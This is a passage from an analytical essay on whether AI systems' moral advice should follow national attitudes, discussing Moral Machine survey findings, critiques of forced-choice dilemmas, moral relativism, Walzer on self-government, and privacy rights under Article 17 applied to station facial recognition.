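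An AMCE of 0.49 for age means that players saved the younger group about three times out of four. It doesn't show what share of players favoured the young. A quarter of them could have always saved the old, or everyone could have leaned towards the young but sometimes let another factor decide. Comparisons between countries are ambiguous in the same way, since a low national figure could reflect either disagreement within the country or a shared view that age is not very important.

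Anyone with an internet connection could play, and the players were not typical of their countries. Most of the 492,921 who completed a survey about themselves were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. This probably didn't distort the overall results much. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion each changed the preferences by less than 0.1, and none of them reversed a preference. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match census data, the direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference about pedestrians and passengers. They report no such check for other countries.

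### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The smallest sample was 101 people and the largest 448,125, so some national figures are much less certain than others. Each country had nine AMCEs, which the researchers put on a common scale so that no factor would dominate. An algorithm then repeatedly joined the countries, or groups of countries, whose nine scores were most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

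- **Western:** North America and many European countries with Protestant, Catholic or Orthodox traditions
- **Eastern:** East Asian countries such as Japan and Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** Latin America, France, and some territories with a history of French rule or influence

The preferences for saving the young and people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had an unusually strong preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed on whether to save pedestrians or passengers, or on jaywalking. Translation doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because the same clusters appeared among players who looked only at the pictures.

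Players' preferences also varied with their country's culture and institutions. Players in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving more lives and saving the young. In countries with more economic inequality, players favoured executives over homeless people more strongly. Players in richer countries and those with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women had better health and survival prospects.

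Awad and colleagues are generous in describing the preferences as "highly correlated" with such variables, because the rank correlations, which compare the order of countries, are only between about 0.3 and 0.5. The correlation with inequality is 0.41, about as strong as the one between economic growth and support for surveillance in the WVS, which seemed weak. The correlations do make it unlikely that the national differences are just noise. But the differences could still partly reflect who plays the game in each country, because internet users in a poor country may be a more privileged group than those in a rich one.

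The link with inequality is also awkward for anyone who wants cars to follow local preferences. One explanation Awad and colleagues suggest is that people who see inequality every day come to treat it as normal in their moral choices. A car that followed those choices would protect the poor less in the countries where the gap between rich and poor is already widest.

### Do countries disagree, or only differ in strength?

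In all 130 countries, players on average preferred to save more lives, younger lives and people of higher status, which are three of the most discussed factors. Ng and Kasneci (2026) found this in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* when they checked the original data before using them to test language models. Japan had the weakest preference for saving more lives, but its AMCE was still 0.374, which means Japanese players saved the larger group about 69 percent of the time.

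The project's website rescales each preference so that the country with the weakest one scores 0 and the country with the strongest scores 1. The scores show only how countries compare, although Japan's 0 on saving more lives looks like indifference and China's 0.10 on saving the young looks close to it. South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* wrongly reported that Japanese and Chinese people were likely to spare the old over the young. Players in both countries favoured the young, though less strongly than players elsewhere did.

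The agreement may not extend to all nine factors. Awad and colleagues found a preference for women in "nearly all" countries, which implies a few exceptions. Some countries may well have the opposite preference on factors where the global preference is as small as 0.10 or 0.06.

Countries that share the same preferences can still make opposite decisions if those preferences differ in strength. Suppose a car must hit either one child or two elderly people. Players in two countries might all prefer to save the young and to save more lives. If players in the first country give more weight to age and players in the second give more weight to numbers, most in the first will save the child and most in the second will save the two elderly people. Cars adapted to each country's attitudes would then behave differently in the same crash.

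### The missing option

The Moral Machine gives players no way to say that a car should ignore gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the game therefore makes people appear to want unequal treatment. They imagine a version that makes people choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal a racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

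Their main study used samples of 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons that roughly matched each population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two versions of a questionnaire. In the first, people had to choose, for instance, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. The second added the option to treat the lives of both groups equally. A follow-up study of 843 Americans reworded this option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering anyone's personal features.

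| Who is at risk | Forced to choose: saved the favoured group (percent) | Main study: treat equally (percent) | Follow-up: treat equally (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women or men | 87.7 (women) | 97.9 | 92.6 |
| Children or elderly people | 96.1 (children) | 77.3 | 61.1 |
| More people or fewer | 99.6 (more) | 39.7 | 17.9 |

Most people in the follow-up also wanted cars to ignore fitness (88.8 percent) and status (84.7 percent). The two exceptions were that a majority in both studies wanted cars to save more people, and 53.1 percent in the follow-up wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 percent of 993 Americans chose a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, over one that also considered features such as age, gender and status.

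The gender results show how little a forced choice can reveal. An AMCE of 0.12 means that Moral Machine players saved women only about 56 percent of the time when other factors also varied. When gender was the only difference, 87.7 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents saved women. A slight preference can decide nearly every case when the options differ in no other way, and almost everyone dropped this one when they had another option.

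### The reply

Awad and his co-authors answered in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They objected that the wording of the main study favoured equality, because only the equality option didn't mention killing. One could describe the same policy as letting the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". This is a fair criticism. With more neutral wording in the follow-up, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

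They also had data from an unpublished part of the game. After 13 dilemmas, players could open a page with a slider for each of the nine factors. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a player who wanted the car to ignore age could set the slider in the middle. More than 99 percent of the players who saw the page moved at least one slider, which left 585,531 people to analyse.

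On the sliders, players most often chose the middle position for fitness, gender, pedestrians versus passengers and staying on course, but not for humans over pets, more lives, younger lives or legal crossing. Social status was the only real surprise, because players had clearly favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that players wouldn't want a car to act on.

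The sliders are weaker evidence than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at an estimate of the player's preference, based on the choices they had just made, so the easiest thing to do was leave it there or move it slightly. Paulo and colleagues add that people may not want to contradict their earlier decisions. For example, someone who has just chosen to save several children may be reluctant to say that age shouldn't matter.

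Even so, the two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both methods show broad support for saving more lives and little support for considering gender, fitness or status. Bigman and Gray were therefore right that the game's forced choices can't show that people want a car to discriminate, and their results for gender, fitness and status held up when the question was worded more fairly. Awad and colleagues showed that an equality option doesn't remove every preference. They still disagree about age. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to ignore it, but most slider users did not, and each method pushed people towards the answer they gave.

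"Equally" is also vague. Paulo and colleagues point out that it could mean ignoring personal features and following a general rule, such as staying in lane, or it could mean choosing at random. A random choice between one person and five would kill the five half the time, which hardly anyone seems to want. Still, many participants in experiments in Germany and the United States preferred to let chance decide between lives. Paulo and Bigman have since co-written a paper proposing the term "impartiality" instead of "equality".

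### Would the clusters survive an equality option?

No published study seems to have tested this. Bigman and Gray surveyed only the United States and Britain, and acknowledge that preferences may vary across cultures. The reply combined slider users from all countries. A newer study, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), includes a "treat equally" option in a dilemma about a self-driving car, but it examines how an AI teammate affects a group's moral reasoning, not how countries differ.

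The gap matters because several of the differences between clusters concern factors that most people choose to disregard when given the option. The Southern cluster stands out for its preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. If most Southern players would also choose to treat people equally on these factors, as Americans and Britons did, much of what makes the cluster distinctive would disappear. In that case, a developer who had programmed cars for Latin America to favour fit people would have built in a preference that few people there wanted.

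The Moral Machine could also have missed a large disagreement between countries. Suppose 80 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another want cars to ignore age. The two countries' forced choices might still look almost the same, but the equality option would reveal the difference.

Awad and colleagues could partly settle the question by reporting the slider results for each cluster, since the game recorded players' locations. A better test would offer random samples of people in all three clusters a neutrally worded option to ignore each factor, with an explanation of what the car would do instead.

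### The German rules and the purpose of the data

In 2017, a year before the results appeared, a German government commission published ethical rules for self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues compare their findings with two of these rules. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life, which matches the strongest preference in the game. Rule 9 prohibits distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age, but leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

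Awad and colleagues see a clear clash between the German rule against considering age and the public's wish to save children. But the clash depends on how researchers ask the question. Bigman and Gray cite the same rule as an example of the equal treatment people want, and 61.1 percent of the Americans in their follow-up agreed with it on age. On gender, fitness and status, the rule matches what people say when they can choose equal treatment, at least in the countries where researchers have asked.

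Awad and colleagues write that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and prepare for a backlash when a car first sacrifices a child, but they don't say that Germany should change its rule. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers behind the game, later wrote that trusting experts was fine, but regretted that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, especially where the experts disagreed.

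The researchers mostly propose modest uses for the data. They caution that the players selected themselves, so policymakers shouldn't treat the results as the final word on what a society prefers. They also don't think public preferences should necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But they think manufacturers and governments should know about those preferences, because people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the cars' rules offensive. That is an argument about predicting public reactions, like a warning to the German station operator to expect protests.

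The article looks for "universal machine ethics" and doesn't propose programming cars differently for each country. It offers the preferences for sparing humans, more lives and younger lives as building blocks for discussing such an ethics, and treats the differences between individualistic and collectivistic cultures as a possible obstacle. The researchers go further only near the end, where they hope that communities will decide what is right and make machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

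The philosopher John Harris thinks even the modest use goes too far. In a critique that Paulo and colleagues discuss, he compares the project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. Paulo and colleagues reply that although majorities can be wrong, moral philosophers can be too, and their intuitions seem no less sensitive to the order and framing of cases. This is a good reason to collect public opinion along with other evidence, but Paulo and colleagues accept that a society must be able to reject a majority's wish to sacrifice a minority.

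### Trolleys in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered the classic dilemmas on which its car-crash scenarios are based. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed 70,000 people's answers to three of these dilemmas. In each, a runaway railway car will kill five people unless a bystander sacrifices one.

- In *Switch*, the bystander diverts the car to a side track, where it kills one person. On average across countries, 81 percent approved.
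- In *Loop*, the side track leads back to the five, so the car stops only because it hits the one person. Approval was 72 percent.
- In *Footbridge*, the bystander pushes a large person off a bridge into the car's path. Approval was 51 percent.

All 42 countries had the same order, which suggests that people everywhere distinguish between these ways of causing a death. Willingness to sacrifice the one person differed a lot between countries, especially for Footbridge. Americans were much more willing than Chinese or Japanese participants. But Americans were among the most willing in the West, and the Chinese and Japanese among the least willing in Asia, so studies that compare only these countries exaggerate the contrast between East and West.

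Fewer people accepted the sacrifice in societies with low *relational mobility*, where it is hard to form new relationships (correlations of 0.56 to 0.67). Awad and colleagues explain this by arguing that people distrust those who endorse such sacrifices, and that losing a friend's trust is worse when new friends are hard to find. If so, people in some countries may just be more reluctant to say they approve, which would be a mild form of preference falsification. The researchers think the pressure could also change what people believe, and they can't distinguish the two effects with their data.

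This sample was no more representative than the players of the main game. Of the roughly 20,000 people who gave demographic details, 75 percent were men, 75 percent were under 32 and 73 percent had been to college. The common order is probably more reliable than the national levels, because it appeared in every country despite differences in who took part.

A later test supports the idea that people in different countries draw the same moral distinctions but to varying degrees. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (*Situational factors* (2022)) reports that personal force, such as pushing someone, affected people's judgements in all three clusters of countries studied (Eastern, Southern and Western). But it found no strong link between these judgements and whether a culture was individualistic or collectivistic. The dilemmas differed from those in the Moral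 Machine, so this doesn't contradict the link found there, but it is a reason not to use individualism as a general guide to a country's views on sacrifice.

### When the car distributes risk

Real self-driving cars constantly make small choices, such as how much room to leave a cyclist when this means driving closer to oncoming traffic, but they rarely have to choose between two certain deaths. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked nearly 11,000 people in eight countries where in its lane a car should drive, given the likelihood and severity of a collision with each of the other road users. The answers were very similar across countries, and cyclists' answers did not differ significantly from other people's.

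The study doesn't refute the Moral Machine's clusters, because two countries could agree on how much room to leave a cyclist and still disagree about whether to save a child or two elderly people. But a car adjusts its position on every journey and may never have to choose whom to save, so a manufacturer that relied on the Moral Machine would adapt its cars to national differences over decisions they rarely make.

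## The case for following local attitudes

Suppose the surveys had none of these problems, so that people in Germany and China understood the question in the same way, knew how live facial recognition works and answered without fear. Suppose also that most Chinese people accepted it at their stations, while most Germans did not. A developer would still need a reason to let those results decide what an AI system tells the railway. The best reason does not depend on moral relativism, although some others do.

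### Right and wrong relative to a group

The relativist's argument is the most direct:

1. What is right in a society depends on that society's standards, and no standards are correct for everyone.
2. Chinese standards permit live recognition at stations, and German standards do not.
3. So the cameras are right in China and wrong in Germany, and a system that gives correct moral advice will say so.

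Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, uses driving rules as an example of something that falls short of relativism. Drivers in England and France keep to different sides because they follow the same principle, which is to drive on the side that law and custom designate. For Harman, relativism about conduct requires that a moral demand apply to one person and not to another, and that no more basic demand on both of them explain this by their different situations. A universalist can therefore accept different rules for the two stations, as long as one principle accounts for both.

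Harman believes that such deeper differences exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), he holds that telling people they ought to do something implies that they have a motivating reason to do it. He thinks people usually have such reasons only because they have implicitly agreed with others on how to behave, so members of different groups can have different obligations. Perhaps Chinese passengers and their railway have an implicit agreement that permits the cameras, while German passengers and their railway do not.

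The encyclopedia raises an objection especially relevant to surveillance. When a few people hold great power over the rest, it may be prudent for the weaker side to agree, but it isn't obvious that their agreement has any moral authority. Passengers who put up with cameras because they can't prevent them may not have given the railway any right to scan them.

Wong (2023), in *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, defends a more moderate view, that there is a "bounded plurality" of true moralities. Moralities develop within cultures to help people cooperate and to give individuals a coherent set of motives, and more than one morality can do this well. Some traditions put relationships and community first, while others emphasise personal autonomy and rights. At the station, a community-centred tradition might give more weight to public order and a rights-centred one to walking through unobserved,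 and neither need be mistaken. But Wong doesn't think a society's acceptance is enough to make a morality adequate. In earlier work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, he argues that every adequate morality must promote both cooperation and individual flourishing. A developer who agreed with Wong would first have to check the cameras against those requirements, which a survey of attitudes can't do.

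Even a relativist who sets no such limits has to decide whether a society's standards are whatever most people currently think about a practice or the society's fundamental principles, which people sometimes misapply. If they are the principles, a public can be wrong by its own standards. Most respondents in Nandu's Chinese survey wanted an alternative to giving their facial data. If that reflects a basic conviction that nobody should have to give up such data, scanning everyone in the concourse could be wrong in China even though most people say they accept it.

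If current majority opinion sets the standard, anyone who disagrees with it is automatically mistaken. If a Chinese engineer asked the AI system whether the cameras were wrong, it would have to answer no, because most people accept them. Early opponents of slavery would likewise have been wrong until they had persuaded a majority.

Relativists also disagree about whose standards apply when someone in one society judges conduct in another. *Agent relativism* uses the standards of the person being judged, and *appraiser relativism* uses those of the person judging. National adaptation needs agent relativism, because it requires a model built in California to judge a Chinese railway by Chinese standards. But the encyclopedia describes appraiser relativism as the more common position, and on that view a Californian company makes no mistake if its model judges everyone by Californian standards.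 If the user is instead the one judging and the model only assists, the model should follow the railway's managers, whose views on cameras may be nothing like the public's.

### What disagreement shows

The usual argument for relativism starts from moral disagreement:

1. Societies disagree deeply about some practices.
2. Many of these disagreements would remain even if both sides knew the facts and reasoned well.
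3. The best explanation is that neither side is mistaken, because each is right by its own standards.

This argument is more careful than inferring relativism from disagreement alone, since the second premise rules out ordinary errors. But that premise is hard to establish for surveillance. Suppose everyone accepts that the police may scan crowds only if this makes people safer and the police are unlikely to abuse it. People could then disagree about scanning because some trust their police more than others do, even if they all share the same basic values. In the Home Office survey, support varied most with trust in the police.

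Some of the difference between countries may still come from values, since Jin and colleagues found a cultural effect that didn't depend on political trust. Researchers could test this by asking people in both countries to assume the same error rate, the same list of wanted people and equally honest police. Any remaining gap would be better evidence of different values, though some respondents would probably find it hard to assume that the police are honest.

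If Germans and Chinese people differ mainly in how much they trust the authorities, the AI system should take account of how trustworthy those authorities actually are. Public trust is some evidence of that, but people can also trust authorities that hide their abuses, and those people need a warning more than a sceptical public does.

The argument from disagreement also applies within countries, which undermines the case for national adaptation. Germans disagree among themselves about facial recognition. If some of them would still disagree after learning all the facts, the same reasoning implies that neither side is mistaken. Moral truth would then be relative to individuals, a view the encyclopedia calls subjectivism, and the system would have no German answer to give.

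Persistent moral disagreement might equally mean that nobody knows the moral truth, or that there is none. Neither conclusion gives the majority's view special authority. Well-informed philosophers also disagree about relativism, so a relativist who treats lasting disagreement as evidence against objective truth must explain why relativism is an exception.

### Does relativism require tolerance?

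For many people, the appeal of relativism is that it seems to require respect for other cultures. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that there was no way to show that one culture's values were better than another's. The argument from tolerance goes a step further:

1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.
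3. A foreign AI system that opposed cameras which a society accepts would be doing exactly that.

In *Interlude*, a chapter of his 1972 introduction to ethics, the philosopher Bernard Williams calls this kind of relativism "possibly the most absurd view to have been advanced even in moral philosophy". His main objection is that it is inconsistent. Relativists first claim that things are right or wrong only for a given society, but then conclude that it is wrong for any society to interfere with another. Their first claim could at most show that non-interference is right *for our society*, which may be false. If a developer's own society approved of spreading its values abroad, relativism would not require the developer to accept the Chinese public's complaints.

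Williams argues only that the nature of morality can't rule out interference in advance. He acknowledges that outsiders have often intervened without understanding what they saw, and with more brutality than they were trying to stop. A burglar who finds the owner of a house trying to murder someone has no right to be there, but isn't obliged to stand by. Similarly, a company's status as an outsider is relevant to what its system should do in China, but doesn't settle the question.

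The best relativist answer comes from Wong, who adds a moral principle instead of trying to derive tolerance from relativism alone. His *justification principle*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, this principle rules out more interference. When another society's standards really don't include our right to a free press, we may have no argument for imposing it that its members have reason to accept, and in that case we should leave them alone.

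This avoids the inconsistency, but it applies only to people who accept the principle. Wong derived the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, though Wong thought relativists might have other reasons to accept it. More recently, he has argued that every adequate morality must value accommodation, which includes living peacefully with people one disagrees with and being willing to learn from them. Accommodation is a better basis for tolerance, but it comes from the universal part of Wong's theory.

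At the station, the justification principle applies to the railway as well as to the foreign company. Scanning someone's face is arguably a form of interference, so the railway would need a justification that an objecting passenger could accept, and other passengers' approval doesn't provide one.

Tolerance also demands less than national adaptation, which would require an AI system to agree that the cameras are right. Tolerance, as philosophers usually discuss it, means not interfering with conduct one disapproves of, and a tolerant person can still voice that disapproval. The system could tell the Chinese operator that scanning everyone is wrong and explain why, without trying to obstruct the project.

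### The charge of exporting values

Part of the case for national adaptation is an objection to the alternative, in which a few companies, mostly in rich countries, decide how the most widely used models respond to moral questions, and the rest of the world receives the result as if it were neutral. Writers on "decolonial" AI compare this with colonial rule, when outsiders also classified people's ways of life and decided which to correct. Varshney makes one version of this objection, charging that developers pass off their own values as universal.

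*Culture in the Code* asks why machine-learning researchers should have the authority to interpret other people's values, since technical skill doesn't bring an understanding of other cultures. It acknowledges that anthropologists once made the same mistake. They developed many of their most influential concepts in the service of colonial administrations, and often assumed that one culture's logic was universal. The article compares AI developers to anthropologists in 1920, confident in their methods and mostly unaware of how their categories affect the people they describe.

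The field seems to have given little thought to what values are. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define the term and many use preferences as a substitute. Attempts to include other cultures can also be superficial. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a method that trains a model on a short list of written principles, one of which is to prefer the answer least likely to offend "a non-western audience". This principle treats most of humanity as a single audience and leaves the model to infer what would offend that audience.

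These criticisms are good reasons to distrust a developer's default answers about the station, but they don't support replacing those answers with survey results. *Culture in the Code* objects to the assumption that researchers can extract people's values, turn them into numbers and train a system to maximise them. Training a system on a score for "Chinese acceptance of facial recognition" would rely on that assumption. The article uses Clifford Geertz's distinction between "thin" description, which records only behaviour, and "thick" description, which includes what the behaviour means to those involved. A rapid movement of one eyelid could be a twitch, a wink or a parody of a wink, and a tick next to "accept" is just as ambiguous. Bravansky and colleagues also criticise the use of fixed survey data, and recommend asking people which values matter to them for each AI system.

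The article's remedy is to give affected communities more power to interpret their own values. Under national adaptation, a company in California could still choose the survey, decide what the answers mean and train the model accordingly. The Chinese passengers would have supplied the data without gaining control over how the company uses it.

National adaptation could also preserve too little diversity. *Culture in the Code* compares uniform AI to the scientific forestry of eighteenth-century Germany, which replaced mixed woodland with rows of timber trees. Yields rose at first, but over several generations the soil deteriorated and the trees became vulnerable to storms and disease. A model with one set of values for each country would be like about two hundred smaller plantations instead of a single large one, because its values would still be uniform within each country.

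Deference to local custom has its own colonial history. Williams notes that relativism was popular with British administrators in places such as West Africa. He thinks it may have done some good there, but adds that African nationalists could well deplore its tribalist and conservative implications. An outsider who wants to respect "the local view" must first decide whose view that is, and chiefs and reformers may disagree. A government that wants foreign surveillance technology has an interest in being accepted as the voice of its people.

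The charge of imperialism is also a moral claim that its supporters apply to everyone. If it is wrong for any rich society to impose its values on a poorer one, at least one moral standard holds everywhere. Relativism is therefore a poor basis for the charge, though this doesn't weaken the charge itself.

### A community's right to decide for itself

A more promising foundation is collective self-government:

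1. A political community has the right to settle its own public questions, within limits, even if it settles them wrongly.
2. Whether the police may scan faces at railway stations is such a question.
3. A foreign company is not a member of the community, so it has no right to settle the question on the community's behalf.
4. The company should therefore not use its AI system to impose its own answer.

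This is probably the strongest argument, because even someone who is certain that the cameras are wrong can accept it. In *Philosophy and Democracy*, Walzer (1981) imagines two buttons on his desk that would put policies A and B into effect. He believes that A is right, but his fellow citizens have chosen B. As a democrat, he should press B and go on arguing for A. Walzer takes from Rousseau the idea that people who must obey the law can be free only if they also make it. Their right to make it doesn't depend on their getting the answer right.

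The German parliament has authorised live recognition at stations. A company that thinks this is a mistake can let its system say so, but it should not have the system quietly put the cameras in useless positions or weaken the matching software, because that would override the public's choice.

China has held no comparable free vote, so the argument has to work differently there. Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), a defense of his theory of just war, argues that foreigners should normally presume some "fit" between a community and its government, because they don't know enough about the community's history, loyalties and resentments to conclude otherwise. The presumption fails in extreme cases, such as massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion, but not under "ordinary" oppression. Citizens may still regard their government as illegitimate and overthrow it, and foreigners may agree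 with them but may not act in their place.

Walzer separates this principle from the harms of war by imagining that Sweden has a chemical which, if added to Algeria's water supply, would painlessly turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. The imagined Algeria is a repressive religious dictatorship, and Walzer much prefers the Swedish system. But he is certain that Sweden must not use the chemical, because Algerians value their own religion and politics, and the outcome would not be their own achievement.

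An AI system that subtly steered millions of Chinese users towards its developer's view of surveillance would be somewhat like the chemical, especially if users couldn't tell that it was steering them. If the system openly gives its reasons, users can reject them, and Walzer doesn't object to foreigners making arguments. This suggests a rule against covert influence, which is much narrower than a rule that the system must share the local opinion.

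Walzer's critics object that his theory protects tyrants, since the choices of a dictator or a military clique aren't the free choices of the community. He replies that no people chooses its institutions freely from a full range of options, and that an authoritarian government can reflect a widely shared way of life. His reply is more persuasive as an argument against invading a country than for helping its government. A company that declines to design a surveillance system leaves the Chinese authorities free to build one themselves or hire someone else. Its refusal would come closer to a veto only if it were the only supplier available.

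Helping a government can even be a form of interference. Walzer says that rebels with majority support need foreigners only to refrain from helping the government. Even without a revolution, a foreign company that operates the station's cameras is helping one side of a domestic dispute if the list includes the government's peaceful critics. In that case, Walzer's respect for self-government counts against taking the job.

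The right to decide wrongly also has limits that follow from democracy. Walzer accepts that a majority may not single out particular people or groups for special treatment, and may not give up the debates, assemblies and elections through which it could later change its mind. Using the cameras to find a kidnapped child violates neither limit, but using them to identify everyone at a lawful protest could violate both, however many people approve. Others would add limits based on human rights that don't depend on democracy, but the limits above don't rely on them.

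### Whose standards, and where?

All these arguments depend on knowing which group's view matters. But each passenger at a station belongs to many groups, including a state, a region and perhaps a religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is no objective way to divide humanity into the groups to which moral truth is supposed to be relative, and that choosing between them is itself a moral decision. A Muslim passenger in Berlin may belong to both a nation where most people accept the cameras and a religious community that fears them. If both groups have authority, relativism seems to imply that the cameras are both right and wrong for the same person.

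Defining a society by its shared values doesn't help because, as Williams observes, it makes it trivially true that the society can't survive without them. He mentions Welsh nationalists who spoke of the survival of the Welsh language as if forgetting it would kill people. A developer could likewise define "German society" as the people who hold typical German attitudes to surveillance, but that would leave out many passengers in the station.

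Users are the easiest group for a company to identify, but at the station the only user is the railway.

Self-government gives a better answer for public decisions, since the relevant group is the community that makes the law and lives under it. In Germany, that community is the whole country for the powers of the federal police, but it might be a city or a federal state for other questions. This works less well where a minority has no effective voice. Walzer drops the presumption of fit when a state contains several political communities and one of them is in active revolt, but a minority under intense surveillance may be unable to revolt or even organise.

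It is easier to decide which country's law applies than which country's attitudes do. An English driver in France keeps to the right because French law governs French roads. Likewise, a Chinese tourist in Berlin and a German company that runs a station in China are both subject to the law of the place where the cameras are. But people keep their attitudes when they cross a border. If a German engineer in Shanghai asks whether the cameras are wrong, national adaptation gives no rule for choosing between the attitudes of the engineer's country and those of the station's. A system that went by the user's location could call the project wrong before the engineer flew to Shanghai and acceptable afterwards, although the project hadn't changed.

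People can also often adopt foreign attitudes in place of their own. In later work discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams defended a "relativism of distance", on which it is inappropriate to call an outlook just or unjust if we could never adopt it, such as that of a medieval samurai. This doesn't apply to the two stations, because Germans can adopt a more permissive view of facial recognition, as their parliament recently did, and Chinese citizens can adopt a stricter one. Each public has a practical reason to hear what the other thinks, and a system that only reflected national opinion would make that harder.

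### Can a poll stand in for a decision?

The right to self-government covers decisions that a community makes, and a poll result is not such a decision. If 67 percent of voters approved the cameras in a free referendum, everyone entitled to vote would have had a say, both sides would have had time to campaign, and voters would have known that the result would take effect. None of this is true when 67 percent of a sample accepts facial recognition in an online questionnaire. Most of the public doesn't know that the survey is taking place, and the respondents have no reason to think they are authorising anything.

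Polls and decisions can therefore conflict, as they may have in Germany. A random sample may represent Germans' views on station cameras better than parliament does, because few of them probably choose a party for its policy on that issue. But representing opinions accurately doesn't confer the authority to make a law. A company that followed the poll over the statute would be choosing which expression of the public's will to recognise, and a foreign company has no right to make that choice.

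Small random groups can decide for a community. Walzer describes how citizens in ancient Athens could appeal against a law passed by the assembly, and a jury chosen by lot would put the law on trial. Some citizens prosecuted it, others defended it, and the jury's verdict overrode the assembly. Like a survey sample, the jurors were few and chosen at random, but the community had given them the power to decide, and they heard both sides first. A modern citizens' panel on station cameras could have similar authority if a parliament granted it.

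Where there are no free elections, a poll may be the best available evidence of what people want. It can inform an AI system's advice, for instance by showing that many passengers want a staffed gate. But poll answers aren't consent, even where no better procedure exists, and a government that forbids its people to vote on the cameras can't substitute a survey in which they said they didn't mind them.

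## The case for standards that hold everywhere

A free referendum on the station cameras would carry more authority than a poll, but it would still leave some passengers outvoted. Universalists think these passengers keep certain rights however large the majority is. The most relevant right for live facial recognition is the right to privacy. If that right is universal, passengers in Berlin and Shijiazhuang have the same claim not to have their faces scanned without good reason, even if most people in one of those cities don't mind.

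### Article 17 and its tests

The main legal source for this right is Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966. It protects everyone against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. Germany has ratified the treaty. China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it, so it hasn't accepted the same legal duties. But the universalist's claim is a moral one, which doesn't depend on whether a government has ratified a treaty.

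The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988) explains what "unlawful" and "arbitrary" mean in Article 17. Interference with privacy is unlawful if no law provides for it. Interference that a law provides for is still arbitrary if it conflicts with the aims of the treaty or is unreasonable in the circumstances. A parliament therefore can't satisfy Article 17 just by passing a law.

Some articles of the treaty list the permitted reasons for restricting a right, but Article 17 doesn't, as OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014) points out. (OHCHR is the UN's human rights office.) UN bodies have instead worked out tests from the words "arbitrary or unlawful", drawing on court decisions, the committee's own practice and guidelines by legal experts. For the station, the tests come to four questions:

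- Legality: does a clear, public law allow this kind of surveillance?
- Legitimate aim: is the purpose one that human rights law permits, such as protecting lives?
- Necessity: does the system work, and would a less intrusive method do as well?
- Proportionality: is the benefit large enough to outweigh the harm to everyone it affects?

UN human rights bodies have consistently read Article 17 this way, according to a UN report excerpted by the Cyber Policy Portal. The United States has disputed the reading, arguing that the text prohibits only what is arbitrary or unlawful. States as a group have also been cautious. A resolution of the UN Human Rights Council (2023) recognised a need to "examine" these principles in relation to surveillance, wording that commits states to little.

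OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2022) applies the tests to cameras in public places. People keep some right to privacy there, and facial recognition interferes with it on a mass scale because the software processes the face of everyone on camera. OHCHR accepts that public surveillance can have legitimate aims, but it regards general monitoring of public places as "almost invariably disproportionate" and wants surveillance limited to particular places and times. It also doubts that cameras achieve much, since most studies find at best a modest reduction in some crimes, such as theft from vehicles, and generally no effect on violent crime.

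Suppose the German police switch on live facial recognition for three hours to find a kidnapped child. With 100,000 passengers a day spread evenly over 20 hours, the software would scan about 15,000 faces. If the police left it on all year in case somebody on a list walked past, it would make 36.5 million scans. The short search could pass all four tests, provided that giving staff the child's photograph wouldn't work as well. The permanent system would use the same cameras and software, but it would almost certainly fail the last test.

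Public opinion can still matter, even though popularity is not one of the tests. The legality test requires a law, and in a democracy a majority has to pass it. OHCHR also recommends public debate about surveillance. Surveys can supply evidence of harm, such as the Home Office survey's finding that some people would avoid an area with live recognition. But a high approval rate doesn't show that the cameras work, that no milder measure would do, or that the burden on those who object is small.

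The committee does allow for local meanings. It interprets "family" as each society understands it, and asks states to report what "home" means in theirs. It also calls the protection of privacy "necessarily relative", but relative to what a society needs rather than to local values. Its reason is that people live together, so the authorities sometimes need to know things about them. Even then, the committee would let the authorities demand only essential information.

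### Why a majority can't waive the right

The reason for leaving popularity out is an argument about who can give up a right:

1. People can waive their own right to privacy, but nobody can waive it for them without their authority.
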